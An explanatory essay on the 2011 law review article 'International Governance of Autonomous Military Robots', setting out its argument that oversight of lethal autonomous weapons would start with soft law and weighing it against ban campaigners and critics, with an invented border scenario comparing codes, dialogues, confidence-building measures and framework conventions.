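# "International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots" (2011): the case for starting with soft law

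## The 2011 article, its authors and the weapons it concerned

*International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots* (2011), by Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and nine co-authors, is a law review article about how states might oversee robots that can kill without a human in control. It appeared in the June 2011 issue of the *Columbia Science and Technology Law Review*, volume 12, pages 272 to 315. American forces were then flying armed drones over Afghanistan and Pakistan by remote control, and no treaty dealt specifically with military robots. The authors considered the weapons that might follow, which they called "lethal autonomous robots" (LARs), and surveyed ways for governments to control them, from binding treaties to voluntary codes. Diplomats now more often speak of autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

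### The authors and their aim

Marchant was a law professor at Arizona State University, and two of his co-authors, Lyn Gaudet and Orde Kittrie, worked at the same law school. Allenby taught engineering and ethics at the university. Ronald Arkin directed the mobile robot laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology, where Jason Borenstein ran programmes in research ethics. Patrick Lin taught philosophy at California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly). Of the other four, Edward Barrett and George Lucas worked at the US Naval Academy's Stockdale Center for Ethical Leadership, Richard O'Meara was a retired army brigadier general, and Jared Silberman advised a Navy weapons office on arms control law.

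The eleven wrote as the autonomous robotics group of CETMONS, the Consortium for Emerging Technologies, Military Operations and National Security. Three ethics centres founded the consortium: the Lincoln Center at Arizona State, the Inamori Center at Case Western Reserve University and the Stockdale Center. It existed by October 2009, when the science news site PhysOrg introduced it in *Organization analyzes how new war weapons will impact society* (2009), with Allenby as chair. Besides robots, it covered nanotechnology, neurotechnology, human enhancement and cyberweapons, according to *Ethics Group Joins Military Technology Consortium* (2011), from Lin's Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group, which joined in April 2011. In ASU News' *Article by law professor looks at implications of lethal autonomous military robots*, Allenby said the consortium aimed to understand how technology and war shape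 each other, so as to enhance the military's long-term advantage and security.

Wendell Wallach, a Yale ethicist, did not write the article, though readers sometimes attribute it to him. Marchant and colleagues cite *Moral Machines* (2009), Wallach's book with Colin Allen, on how hard it is to predict the dangers such robots will bring. The confusion is understandable, since Marchant and Wallach together edited *Emerging technologies*, a collection on ethics and law, and Allenby's volume on military technology is part of *The Library of Essays on the Ethics of Emerging Technologies*, a Routledge series under Wallach's name. But Wallach and Marchant disagreed about a ban. In 2010 Wallach signed a statement demanding a prohibition on autonomous robot weapons, whereas Marchant told ASU News, "We're not saying that military robots should be banned".

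The authors wanted discussion within and between states before anyone deployed the weapons. Their conclusion says they have "not tried to prescribe a specific action or form of oversight". After covering the history of military robots and the ethical questions, they go through existing rules, then treaties, then softer arrangements, and add that governments could combine several of these. They do leave the choice of instrument open, apart from forecasting that soft law would probably come first, but they are less neutral about the weapons themselves. They treat it as settled that armies will eventually deploy autonomous robots, and their history section draws, with permission, on Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), including its list of reasons why robots might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.

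### What counts as a lethal autonomous robot

The article's abstract defines lethal autonomous robots (LARs) as robotic weapons "capable of exerting lethal force without human control or intervention". The article later explains why none of the three words is simple. "Lethal" describes a function. A machine with a gun and a program to identify, verify and eliminate a human target is lethal, but the same machine may carry cargo the next day. "Autonomous" means that the platform can make the necessary decisions without a person, but those decisions may have nothing to do with killing. A cargo robot that finds its own route is also autonomous. The article acknowledges that some definitions of "robot" cover anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them. Those definitions include much old hardware, such as the Navy's Phalanx gun, which can search for, track and engage a target by itself,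 and even the anti-personnel mine.

The authors' hard cases show where their definition fails. A "smart" land mine lies inert until its sensors detect the right conditions, then jumps or explodes without anyone intervening, so it is a LAR under the definition as written. But so is a mine with a simple trigger, which would mean that LARs had existed for generations before the authors placed them on the "not-too-distant technological horizon". To exclude the simple mine, the definition would need to specify how much the machine must decide for itself, which it does not do.

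Another of their examples is a bomb that glides above the battlefield until it finds an enemy target, sparing cars, buses and homes. A person releases the bomb, and the 2011 wording leaves open whether that counts as human intervention. Two years later, in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, the UN investigator Christof Heyns defined the same class of weapons as those that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention". The words "once activated" and "further" make clear that the definition includes the gliding bomb, even though a person releases it.

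Insect-sized robots raise a different problem, which is whether to classify each machine separately or the swarm as a whole. Each "cybersect", as the authors call them, may be too dumb to be called a robot, while the grid that hundreds of them form may be quite intelligent. A rule based on what a single machine can do would not cover any member of the swarm. The authors also ask how to classify a weapon under the direct control of a distant human brain, an idea they take from an experiment in which a monkey at Duke University moved a robot in Japan by thought. Such a weapon is presumably not a LAR, since a human would control it throughout, though existing rules were not written with that kind of control in mind.

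The example that best supports the article's argument is the Aegis fire-control system on Navy ships, which has four settings. In "semiautomatic", people decide whether to fire. In "automatic special", they set the priorities and Aegis determines how to carry them out. In "automatic", people watch but the system runs without their input, and in "casualty", it does whatever it calculates is necessary to save the ship. The hardware is the same in all four, so whether the ship carries a LAR depends on which setting is selected.

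Marchant and colleagues conclude from cases like these that a LAR is defined mainly by the intent behind it, and that a legal approach aimed at the technology "may be misplaced". They compare LARs to airliners, which were a means of transport until al-Qaeda hijackers used them as weapons. Sensors, software and vehicles will also keep improving for civilian and unarmed uses whatever governments decide about LARs. Nor would a rule on hardware remove the reasons militaries want these robots. Generals in the First World War sent 100,000 men at a time against machine guns, so saving soldiers' lives cannot by itself explain the demand. Marchant and colleagues instead attribute it to an American public that expects its forces to project power anywhere and has grown averse to casualties, and to an ageing population with fewer young people to enlist.

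The argument is persuasive about definitions, but it leaves a problem of verification. "International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots" acknowledges in its chapter on treaties that restrictions based on quantity or intended use can be "exceptionally difficult to verify" without highly intrusive inspections. An inspector can count launchers but would find it much harder to check which setting an Aegis crew will choose in battle. A rule about machines may therefore fail to restrict what it is meant to, while a rule about use may be impossible to check, and the article does not explain how to resolve this.

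### The law that already applied

Hard law, such as the treaty that bans chemical weapons, binds states. It consists mainly of treaties, which a state can decline to ratify and can usually leave. It also includes custom, the rules that grow out of what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it. Soft law, such as a code of conduct for weapons engineers, sets out principles or norms without creating enforceable duties.

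No hard law in 2011 addressed LARs by name, but international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that limits how wars are fought, applied to them as to any weapon. Marchant and colleagues list five principles of it that the United States acknowledges and generally honours:

- States may not use weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering.
- Military necessity justifies only lawful force that is indispensable for making the enemy submit promptly, at the least cost in lives and resources.
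- Proportionality rules out an attack if the incidental deaths and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected.
- Discrimination (many lawyers say "distinction") obliges attackers to direct their fire at specific military objectives and forbids methods that strike soldiers and civilians alike.
- Command responsibility makes superiors liable if they fail to act against illegal conduct that they could have foreseen.

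Autonomy has least to do with the rule on unnecessary suffering, since a machine gun inflicts the same wounds whether or not a robot fires it. Yet the authors consider this rule the best ground for bringing LARs under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, because the treaty's preamble cites the rule. They concede in a footnote that some roboticists would contest the claim.

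The serious doubts concerned discrimination and proportionality. The roboticist Noel Sharkey held that no computer could tell combatants from innocents at close quarters, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow thought judgements of proportionate force depended too much on context for machines to make reliably in the foreseeable future. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, several Iraqis surrendered by raising makeshift white flags to an unarmed American drone that was spotting for a battleship's guns. People watching the drone's pictures could understand the gesture, but an autonomous drone would have to recognise it unaided. Arkin replied, in an argument the article repeats, that a robot has no need to protect itself and can therefore hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It also feels no fear or anger, and engineers could design it not to distort new information to fit its expectations,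 a human failing that may have contributed to the USS *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Nobody had yet built machines with these abilities, as the authors acknowledge when they expect them "despite the current state of the art".

Command responsibility assumes that someone can be held responsible. Sparrow had found profound difficulties with holding the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine itself responsible. "International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots" takes no position on whether he was right, but it warns civilians who write the software. In a scenario borrowed from P. W. Singer's *Wired for War*, a bartender points a finger like a gun at a customer to cure the customer's hiccups, and a robot sentry shoots the bartender. The article suggests that the programmer might be held responsible for the shooting.

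IHL also includes a procedure for identifying unlawful weapons early, set out in Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. (The body of the article misprints the protocol's year as 1997, but the footnote is correct.) Reviewers must consider the weapon's technical description, its actual performance, and its effects on health and the environment, so they need experts from several disciplines. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) later urged states to begin these reviews at the earliest stages of development and to include technology that could lead to fully autonomous weapons, even if it was not yet armed.

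Two things weaken Article 36 as a check on LARs. The United States, the leading developer in 2011, is not a party to the protocol, although the authors thought it might still set the international standard. A review also depends on evidence about how the weapon performs, which can be hard to predict. Military software runs to millions of lines, written by teams in which no one knows the whole program, and the authors observe that if designers could foresee everything a learning robot would do, they would program the behaviour directly. Marchant and colleagues judged that the principles of IHL were unlikely to constrain LARs adequately on their own, given their ambiguous meaning and uncertain binding status.

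### The debate of 2009 and 2010

Others had reached that view earlier and drawn a bolder conclusion from it. In September 2009 Sharkey and Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC) in Sheffield with the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosopher Peter Asaro. ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009) called for urgent international discussion of an arms control regime. It suggested considering several measures, including a ban on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous unmanned systems and a ban on arming any unmanned system with nuclear weapons.

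A year later, the group held a workshop in Berlin from 20 to 22 September 2010, according to *Arms Control for Robots*, a page by the funder, Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung. The participants adopted a longer statement by majority vote, and 21 of them signed it, according to the founders' account in *Armed military robots* (Altmann, Asaro and colleagues, 2013). Others disagreed with its details or with the ethics and strategy behind it, and some could not vote because of the institutions they worked for. The signatories considered it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon the application of force". They wanted to ban autonomous robot weapons and to limit the range, payload, endurance and numbers of remotely operated ones.

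Those limits on remotely operated machines are the kind of hardware rules that Marchant and colleagues distrusted. The central principle instead concerns who makes the decision, whatever the machine looks like. The drafters also anticipated the problem of old weapons. They accepted that a treaty might make exceptions where automation "has long been customary" or where it was necessary to protect people from immediate threats, and they left the exact definitions to negotiators.

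Philip Alston, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the subject with governments in a report. The UN library lists it as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (2010) and dates it 23 August 2010, but Marchant and colleagues, who quote it from a newspaper story, give October. Alston reported that the number of American unmanned aircraft had grown from fewer than 50 in 2000 to more than 6,000 in 2008. He told the United Nations that no armed robot had yet attacked a target on more than a semi-automated basis. South Korea, however, had begun testing a sentry gun on its northern border that, according to press accounts, could fire by itself if its commanders allowed it.

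Alston drew on work by Arkin, Borenstein and Lin, who would all soon co-author the article. He repeated much of Arkin's case for the robots but added that these "hypothetical advantages" might never appear in actual designs. Militaries did not agree on what "autonomous" meant. Some used the word to mean a capacity for moral reasoning, and others used it for any action without human control, even a thermometer registering the temperature. Alston asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a group of soldiers, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to consider safety standards at least as high as those for comparable manned weapons, testing before deployment, and recording equipment so that investigators could trace wrongful killings. The group could also consider whether anyone should ever fully automate lethal force.

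Marchant and colleagues cited both Alston and the Berlin workshop as evidence of broad agreement that it was time for discussion. They did not accept ICRAC's conclusion, writing that the wisdom of an arms control treaty for LARs was "far from clear" and that ICRAC was a small group whose campaign had not yet gained the momentum to start a new legal regime. They did acknowledge a precedent in ICRAC's favour, since a campaign by non-governmental organisations had led the way to the ban on anti-personnel landmines.

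## Why the authors expected soft law before a treaty

Despite the landmine precedent, Marchant and colleagues expected oversight of LARs to begin with informal measures, "at least initially", because treaties "may not be practicable" in the short term. They give their reasons in different parts of the article and never number them or list them together, so the five premises below are a reconstruction.

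1. Existing law is too ambiguous, and its binding force too uncertain, to constrain LARs on its own.
2. Treaties are slow and costly to negotiate, hard to enforce and hard to adapt. They bind only states that consent, and they reach armed groups only indirectly.
3. Soft law can start quickly, its drafters can update it easily, and it gives more parties a say in the rules.
4. Soft law can lead to binding rules later.
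5. The time to act is short, because a technology becomes hard to control once it is in wide use.

Marchant and colleagues conclude that governments will probably begin with soft law and may move on to a treaty. They word this as a forecast, but most of their premises are also reasons to prefer soft law, so the argument serves as advice too. It depends most heavily on premise 4. They admit that a code of conduct would probably not ensure that armies use the robots ethically, so they need soft law to lead to something firmer.

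### Existing law and the law-abiding robot

The American law professors Anderson and Waxman (2017), in *Debating Autonomous Weapon Systems, Their Ethics, and Their Regulation Under International Law*, dispute premise 1, that autonomous weapons lack adequate rules. They point out that the law on targeting covers every weapon, that states must review new weapons for legality, and that very few weapons have a treaty of their own. In an earlier paper with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department, they saw no reason in principle why an autonomous system could not obey the law of armed conflict, at least in deserts or on the open ocean, where it would meet few civilians (Anderson, Reisner and Waxman 2014, *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems*).

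It is hard to establish how much the reviews achieve. Human Rights Watch reported in *Making the Case* (2016) that fewer than 30 states were known to have a national review procedure, and that no state was known to have abandoned a weapon because it failed a review. Anderson and Waxman had reported in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012) that American military lawyers did reject some proposed weapons, including blinding lasers. Their evidence came from their own interviews, which rather supports the complaint that outsiders cannot monitor the process.

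Premise 1 is narrower than its critics suppose. Marchant and colleagues accept that IHL applies to LARs and say only that its meaning is ambiguous. Anderson and Waxman concede that proportionality is ambiguous, calling the weighing of civilian lives against military advantage a comparison of "apples and oranges" for which no accepted formula exists.

Ronald Arkin's work suggests a different answer to the shortcomings of the law, building robots that obey it better than soldiers do. The article lists several advantages that Arkin expects future robots to have. They would not feel fear or anger, could carry better sensors than human eyes and ears, and could combine information from many sources before firing. A robot working alongside soldiers could also watch for and report war crimes, and its presence alone might deter some.

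If Arkin is right, a ban on LARs would lead to more civilian deaths. That would be a more serious objection to a prohibition than any of the weaknesses in premise 2, yet Marchant and colleagues barely use it. Their chapter on treaties mentions it only in a footnote about what some robotics experts contend. Perhaps the eleven authors could not rest their case on a particular view of the technology because they had declined to defend one. Anderson and Waxman do use the argument, counting the loss of potentially more discriminating weapons among the humanitarian risks of a ban.

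Human Rights Watch argues, against Arkin, that emotion also restrains soldiers. People are more reluctant to kill someone they identify with, and a dictator with an army of robots need not fear that the troops will refuse to fire on a crowd. Its 2016 report also warns about weapons that are lawful only in special conditions. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a lone target in an empty desert. Armies then used them in populated areas, in Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. Arkin's robots would avoid this objection only if they could refuse an unlawful order, and Marchant and colleagues leave open whether a robot should ever have that power.

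### What a treaty could restrict

The article lists six activities that existing agreements prohibit or limit, from which treaty drafters could choose according to their goals and political support. Such restrictions are difficult to apply to a weapon whose autonomy depends on software. The Navy's Aegis system, for example, has four settings. A treaty could allow "semiautomatic", in which the crew decides whether to fire, and outlaw "casualty", in which the system acts alone, but both run on the same hardware. The table gives one precedent from the article for each restriction and adds what an inspector could check.

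| Restriction | Precedent | What an inspector could check on an Aegis ship |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | The Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) forbids states without nuclear weapons to acquire them. | Whether a navy owns Aegis, but not which setting it bought the system to use. |
| Research and development | The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) forbids the development of any chemical munition. | Very little, since a system must detect and track missiles whether or not a person decides to fire. |
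| Testing | The Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963) forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. | That a missile was fired, but not whether a person made the decision. Engineers could also test the software in simulation. |
| Deployment | The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty (2002) made the United States and Russia cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by the end of 2012. | The number of ships at sea, but not the setting that each would use in battle. |
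| Transfer | The Biological Weapons Convention (1972) forbids states to pass such weapons to anyone. | Shipments of radars and launchers, but hardly a software update. |
| Use | The protocol on blinding lasers (1995) forbids the use of lasers designed to blind. | The ship's records after a battle, if the navy keeps them and hands them over unaltered. |

Only the restriction on use addresses the choice of setting directly, and an inspector could check it only afterwards. Negotiators might instead require manufacturers to remove the "casualty" setting, but Anderson and colleagues observe that engineers who can build a system with a human override can probably reprogram it to do without one. A person may also be present but have too little time to intervene. Human Rights Watch cites the American C-RAM gun, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells and gives its operator about half a second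 to overrule it. A ship in "automatic", in which people only watch, could comply with a rule requiring human supervision even if its crew had no time to intervene. To detect that, an inspector would have to study the crew's training and workload as well as the software.

These problems make a treaty harder to enforce, but they do not rule one out. Most states have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, although it has no inspectorate. Without inspections to deter it, the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after ratifying the convention. Human Rights Watch relies more on stigma than on inspection. It argues that a complete ban is easier to enforce than rules on use, because nobody has to judge case by case whether an army has followed them, and that a ban can influence even states that refuse to join. An inspector would still have to establish that a weapon was fully autonomous.

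Some of the complaints about treaties in premise 2 apply to soft law too. Treaties bind only the states that consent to them, but a code of conduct does not legally bind even those states. Treaties reach armed groups through the governments whose territory they operate in, and informal agreements between governments have no better way to reach them. Marchant and colleagues mention one kind of hard law that does not need each state's consent. The UN Security Council can impose arms control rules on every member state, as it did in resolution 1540, and any of the five permanent members can normally block their withdrawal. But any of the five, including the United States, Russia and China, can also veto such a resolution in the first place. Premise 2 still favours soft law on grounds of speed and flexibility.

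### Two bans that came quickly

The landmine ban is a counterexample to the claim that treaties are slow. In October 1996 Canada invited governments to return by the end of 1997 to sign a ban. They adopted the text on 18 September 1997, less than a year later, and it came into force in March 1999.

The negotiators could move that quickly partly because they went ahead without the states most attached to the weapon. When Marchant and colleagues wrote, the United States, China, Russia and 34 other countries were still outside the treaty. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave it, citing the threat from Russia. The ban is therefore good evidence that treaties need not be slow, but it also supports the other objection, that they bind only the states willing to accept them.

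The protocol on blinding lasers is a closer parallel, because governments agreed to it before any army had deployed the weapon. Sweden and Switzerland proposed outlawing blinding as a method of warfare in 1986. States adopted the protocol nine years later, on 13 October 1995, and it took effect in 1998, although the United States did not ratify it until 2009. It bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, whether as their only combat function or as one of several. A treaty can evidently define a weapon by the intent behind it, which is what Marchant and colleagues thought distinguished LARs from other machines.

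The laser ban would be hard to repeat for LARs. Anderson and Waxman attribute its success in considerable part to military officers who disliked the weapon, whereas many officers want more autonomy because it offers speed and keeps soldiers out of danger. The protocol also left states free to develop and stockpile the lasers, and a similar rule for LARs would allow much of what campaigners hoped to prevent.

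*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015), a comment in the *Yale Law Journal*, draws another lesson from landmines. A year before the ban, states had tightened an older protocol on where armies could lay mines and what technical features the mines must have. Countries that rejected the ban generally kept to these milder rules. The comment proposes similar rules for autonomous weapons, with minimum standards for sensors and a means of shutting the weapon down. It acknowledges some evidence that the ban created a norm that strengthened the milder rules, so the two effects are hard to separate. The older protocol was also a treaty, so the comment's reading, if correct, supports modest hard law, which premise 2 treats no differently from an outright ban.

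### Whether soft law leads to a treaty

Marchant and colleagues use the example of genetic engineering to show that informal rules can become binding (premise 4). Scientists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 drew up safety guidelines for their own experiments, and a year later the US National Institutes of Health made a version of them binding on the researchers it funded. The authors thought that codes for military robots could lead to binding rules in a similar way. The comparison is too favorable to such codes, since the institutes could withhold money from a laboratory that disobeyed, and no international body has comparable power over an army.

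Soft law might also take the place of a treaty. Governments that oppose binding rules can point to a voluntary code as proof that they are acting while they continue to develop the weapons. The article gives this worry some support, noting that informal approaches have "in some cases displaced" treaties in other fields. Human Rights Watch raised a similar objection in 2016, when the United States proposed that states discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva produce a non-binding document on weapons reviews. The organisation said that debates about reviews distracted from the weapons themselves and doubted that voluntary norms would constrain governments under the pressure of war. It also warned that by the time shared norms had formed, it would probably be too late to control the weapons.

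The best argument for delaying a treaty is that one signed too early may be worthless. Anderson and colleagues argue that an international instrument will hold only if it largely codifies practices on which states have already converged. They also think that formal negotiations lock governments into rigid positions if they start too soon. They propose work on three levels at once. Governments would talk informally and eventually agree on an instrument, each state would publish its own general policy, and weapons makers and armed forces would develop tests and operating procedures. The instrument could, for example, require every autonomous weapon to have an override or "kill switch". It could be a new CCW protocol or a manual written by experts.

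In 2012 Anderson and Waxman proposed an approach similar to the one Marchant and colleagues expected, but with a more definite aim. They called hopes for a multilateral treaty "misguided" and wanted the United States to work out norms for its own weapons first, then spread them to allies and others, giving up some of its habitual secrecy to do so. Such norms would make it diplomatically harder for rivals to sell or use worse systems. Anderson and Waxman hoped to settle international expectations before supporters of prohibition could. Marchant and colleagues, by contrast, valued soft law partly because it let more people help write the rules, and they did not rule out an eventual ban. Premise 4 may therefore be true and still not reassure campaigners for a ban, because soft law could grow into binding rules that permit the weapons.

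### Acting before the weapons exist

The urgency in premise 5 comes from a problem that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Too little is known about a technology's risks to justify or guide restrictions before it is in use, and by the time it is in use, the interests behind it are too entrenched for regulation to have much effect. Marchant and colleagues thought LARs offered a chance to escape this Collingridge dilemma, because enough was already known to consider how to govern them and armies had not yet deployed them.

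The dilemma could support either soft law or an early ban, depending largely on whether ignorance or entrenchment is the greater danger. A code is easier to revise than a treaty, so it is the better choice if governments most need to change the rules as they learn. But a code may be too weak to stop armies from coming to depend on the weapons, and governments need a firmer rule if that is the greater risk.

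Human Rights Watch was more worried that autonomous weapons would become entrenched. Its 2012 report called for a treaty against the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. The organisation believed that none yet existed, but some experts expected them within 20 to 30 years. It argued that such weapons could not comply with IHL, because telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding what a person intends. Like Sparrow, it foresaw killings for which no commander, programmer or robot could fairly be held responsible, and it added that victims of war could rarely sue the manufacturer. It also warned that leaders who risked no soldiers might go to war more readily. Armed forces were investing more in the technology each year, so Human Rights Watch wanted states to act before it became harder to change course.

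Anderson and Waxman find the first of these arguments remarkable, because it assumes that no machine will ever meet the legal standard, however far artificial intelligence advances. In 2012 they had also rejected a wait-and-see policy as short-sighted, arguing that lawyers should influence weapons while engineers can still change the designs. They object that a ban would have no clear point at which a permitted weapon becomes a prohibited one, because autonomy arrives one function at a time. Human Rights Watch partly conceded this when it wrote that further study would have to determine where to draw the line.

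The campaigners accepted a role for soft law. In the same 2012 report, they asked roboticists to write a professional code of conduct, citing those in synthetic biology and nanotechnology as examples, much as Marchant and colleagues had done. They also suggested that national bans could come before an international one. The disagreement is mainly about timing, since Human Rights Watch wanted governments to pursue a treaty from the start, while Marchant and colleagues expected them to turn to one later, if at all.

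Wendell Wallach combined parts of both positions. In *Framing robot arms control* (2013), Wallach and Colin Allen accepted that negotiators would struggle to define an autonomous action and to monitor such rapidly changing technologies, but they proposed a first step towards limiting the deployment of weapons that can initiate lethal force. Wallach himself thought such weapons were wrong in themselves, because machines lack empathy and judgement and because it is so difficult to hold anyone responsible for what they do. He wanted the American president to declare by executive order that these weapons violated existing IHL, as a step towards an international prohibition. Such an order would require no negotiation with other governments, so it would be as quick as most soft law, but it would start from the principle that Marchant and colleagues had left for later discussion.

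## The four soft-law instruments and how well they work

Marchant and colleagues describe four kinds of soft law that governments could adapt for LARs: codes of conduct, transgovernmental dialogue, confidence-building measures and framework conventions. They support each with precedents from fields such as genetic engineering, nanotechnology and environmental protection. In most of these precedents, a funding agency, a national law or a treaty contributed to the success, which weakens them as evidence for soft law.

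An invented case makes the four instruments easier to compare. Two rival states, Arvia and Belmar, have each placed armed sentry robots along their shared border. The robots have a supervised mode, in which a soldier must approve every shot, and an autonomous mode, in which they fire without an order. A guard looking across the border can't tell which mode a robot is in. Both governments would prefer that neither side used the autonomous mode, but each fears being slower to fire if only the other side uses it.

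### Codes of conduct

A code of conduct is a non-binding and often general statement of responsible behaviour. Almost anyone can write one, including governments, companies, professional societies and campaign groups. A code may set out professional ideals, give guidelines for behaviour or list practices that an institution intends to enforce, and many do all three. Marchant and colleagues suggest that the main benefit may come from the drafting, because people who have to agree on a text learn about the risks and what others consider unacceptable.

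The article's best precedent is the Asilomar guidelines on genetic engineering. It reports that scientists around the world widely complied with the later version, which the National Institutes of Health had made a condition of funding. That condition cannot explain all of the compliance, since many of those scientists presumably had no American grant. Their own governments may have imposed similar rules, a possibility the article does not examine. Stem-cell researchers have a comparable incentive. According to Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem in AI*, they must show that they follow agreed standards if they want to publish in the top journals.

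In synthetic biology, where there was no such gatekeeper, the US government and two industry groups, the International Association Synthetic Biology and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, proposed competing codes to manage the security risks of making genes to order. No code outranks another, so a company could adopt the least demanding one. Marchant and colleagues ask who has the authority to issue a code that others will follow, but they do not answer the question for military robots. The closest thing to a robot code they found in 2011 was a South Korean proposal, whose terms were not yet settled and which dealt mainly with social problems such as people becoming addicted to robots.

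On the border, Arvia might adopt a code under which a soldier approves every shot, while Belmar adopts one under which a soldier only has to be able to stop the robot. Both could truthfully claim to follow a code. Even if they agreed on Arvia's version, Arvia could verify only that Belmar had published it and perhaps trained its soldiers in it. If Belmar secretly switched its robots to the autonomous mode, it would break no law. Arvia might learn of the switch only after a shooting, and Belmar could still claim that a soldier had approved the shot. Belmar's defence ministry could give the code some force by writing it into contracts with the manufacturer, much as the National Institutes of Health attached conditions to grants, but Arvia could not make it do so.

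### Transgovernmental dialogue

In a transgovernmental dialogue, officials from several countries meet regularly and informally to share information and coordinate policy. Unlike a code, a dialogue need not produce a public standard. It changes behaviour when officials put what they have agreed into national rules. Such talks are easy to start, since they need little more than a sponsor for the first meeting. The Meridian Institute, a non-governmental organisation, sponsored the first international dialogue on nanotechnology in 2004, and Japan and the European Union then volunteered to sponsor the next two.

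The article's security precedent is the Australia Group, in which officials from 41 countries tried to stop the spread of materials for chemical and biological weapons. They meet every year and maintain a list of items with both civilian and military uses, which each country agrees to control through its own export rules. Members have no legal duty to each other to do so, but a company that ships a listed chemical without a licence breaks its own country's law. The members also belong to the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons. Because the group helps carry out this existing hard law, its record cannot show how well such talks would work without any.

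Its members also share the goal of keeping dangerous materials away from others, whereas Arvia and Belmar worry mainly about each other. Their officials might still agree on a common test of whether a sentry can tell a farmer from an infiltrator, or require export licences for the software that runs the autonomous mode. Arvia could read Belmar's published regulations and watch for the software abroad. If a Belmar company sold it to a militia, Arvia could protest and stop sharing information, but only Belmar could prosecute the company, and it would be very unlikely to do so if its government had arranged the sale. None of this would change the robots already on the border. The most immediate benefit might be that officials who know each other could talk quickly after a sentry fired by mistake.

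### Confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures (CBMs) are steps that reduce distrust between states through communication, restraint, openness or verification. A government can take them alone or negotiate them with others. A dialogue may aim only to align policies, but a CBM gives a rival some evidence of what a state is doing or temporary relief from a threat. A government that is less afraid of a surprise attack has less reason to let its robots fire first.

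Marchant and colleagues offer the Biosafety Clearing-House, a website where governments post scientific assessments, laws and decisions about biotechnology products, as a precedent for sharing information. But it operates under a binding treaty, the Cartagena Protocol, and they themselves call it "legally-implemented". It also holds information that regulators have fairly little reason to hide, unlike the settings of a weapon.

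For LARs, "International Governance of Autonomous Military Robots" suggests a limited moratorium on deployment, exchanges of technical information on verifying a future agreement, or simply an international conference. It cites no precedent for the moratorium, but there was one before the Asilomar conference. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments until the conference had met, and researchers appear to have complied although no law or funding rule required it. However, that pause was short, and the researchers were not potential military adversaries.

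Arvia and Belmar could design a moratorium in two ways. They could promise not to use the autonomous mode for a year, but neither could check on the other, and cheating might go unnoticed until the year was over. Or they could withdraw the robots from the border, which a satellite or a guard with binoculars could confirm. If Belmar then brought its robots back overnight, Arvia would see them in the morning and could return its own, so it would have risked little by trusting Belmar. But with the robots withdrawn, both armies would also lose the supervised mode and have to send soldiers back to exposed posts. The two states could instead exchange firing records, but a dishonest government could alter them unless engineers from both sides had first agreed on a recorder that reveals tampering.

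### Framework conventions

A framework convention is a treaty that sets up a process and leaves most of the substance for later. It typically provides for annual meetings, perhaps a small secretariat, and a procedure for adding protocols that each member may ratify or decline. Marchant and colleagues call it a hybrid of soft and hard law. Unlike a CBM, which can lapse when relations worsen, a convention creates institutions that continue to meet. Governments that distrust each other or doubt the science can join without much risk because they take on few obligations at first. Membership lets them acknowledge a problem, draw experts to it and show they take it seriously. Marchant and colleagues hope that trust and firmer commitments will follow.

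The ozone treaties followed this pattern. The Vienna Convention of 1985 was weak, but two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which set binding limits on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined. Governments then tightened the protocol repeatedly. Use of the chemicals fell because of these binding rules, so the case is much stronger evidence that soft law can lead to a treaty than that it works by itself.

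The article also lists the climate convention as a prominent example but doesn't compare the outcomes. Governments adopted the convention in 1992 and added the Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets for industrialised countries, in 1997, but the United States never ratified the protocol. The same legal design produced a much weaker result, so much seems to depend on whether the main powers want to take the next step.

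If Arvia and Belmar joined a convention on border robots, they would at first have to attend meetings and perhaps report how many sentries they had, which each could roughly check. Belmar could keep using the autonomous mode, since nothing would yet forbid it. Meanwhile, a technical committee could work out how inspectors might tell a robot's mode from its records. A later protocol could ban the autonomous mode and admit inspectors, and cheating would then breach international law. But Belmar could attend every meeting and never ratify the protocol.

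### Four marks of good governance

Marchant and colleagues hold that successful governance systems have clear expectations, set realistic norms, include everyone with a stake and let people assess the results. By these standards, they find the arrangements of 2011 "wholly inadequate" for military robots. They do not apply the standards to the four soft-law instruments.

An instrument's clarity depends mostly on how it is drafted. A moratorium on any armed robot within five kilometres of the border is much clearer than a promise of appropriate human oversight. Framework conventions are deliberately vague at first, because precise duties would drive some governments away.

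All four instruments do well on realism because governments would give up little by adopting them. This may also be why they would change little. Arvia and Belmar could readily agree to hold a conference, but withdrawing the robots would affect what happens on the border, and they would find that much harder to agree on.

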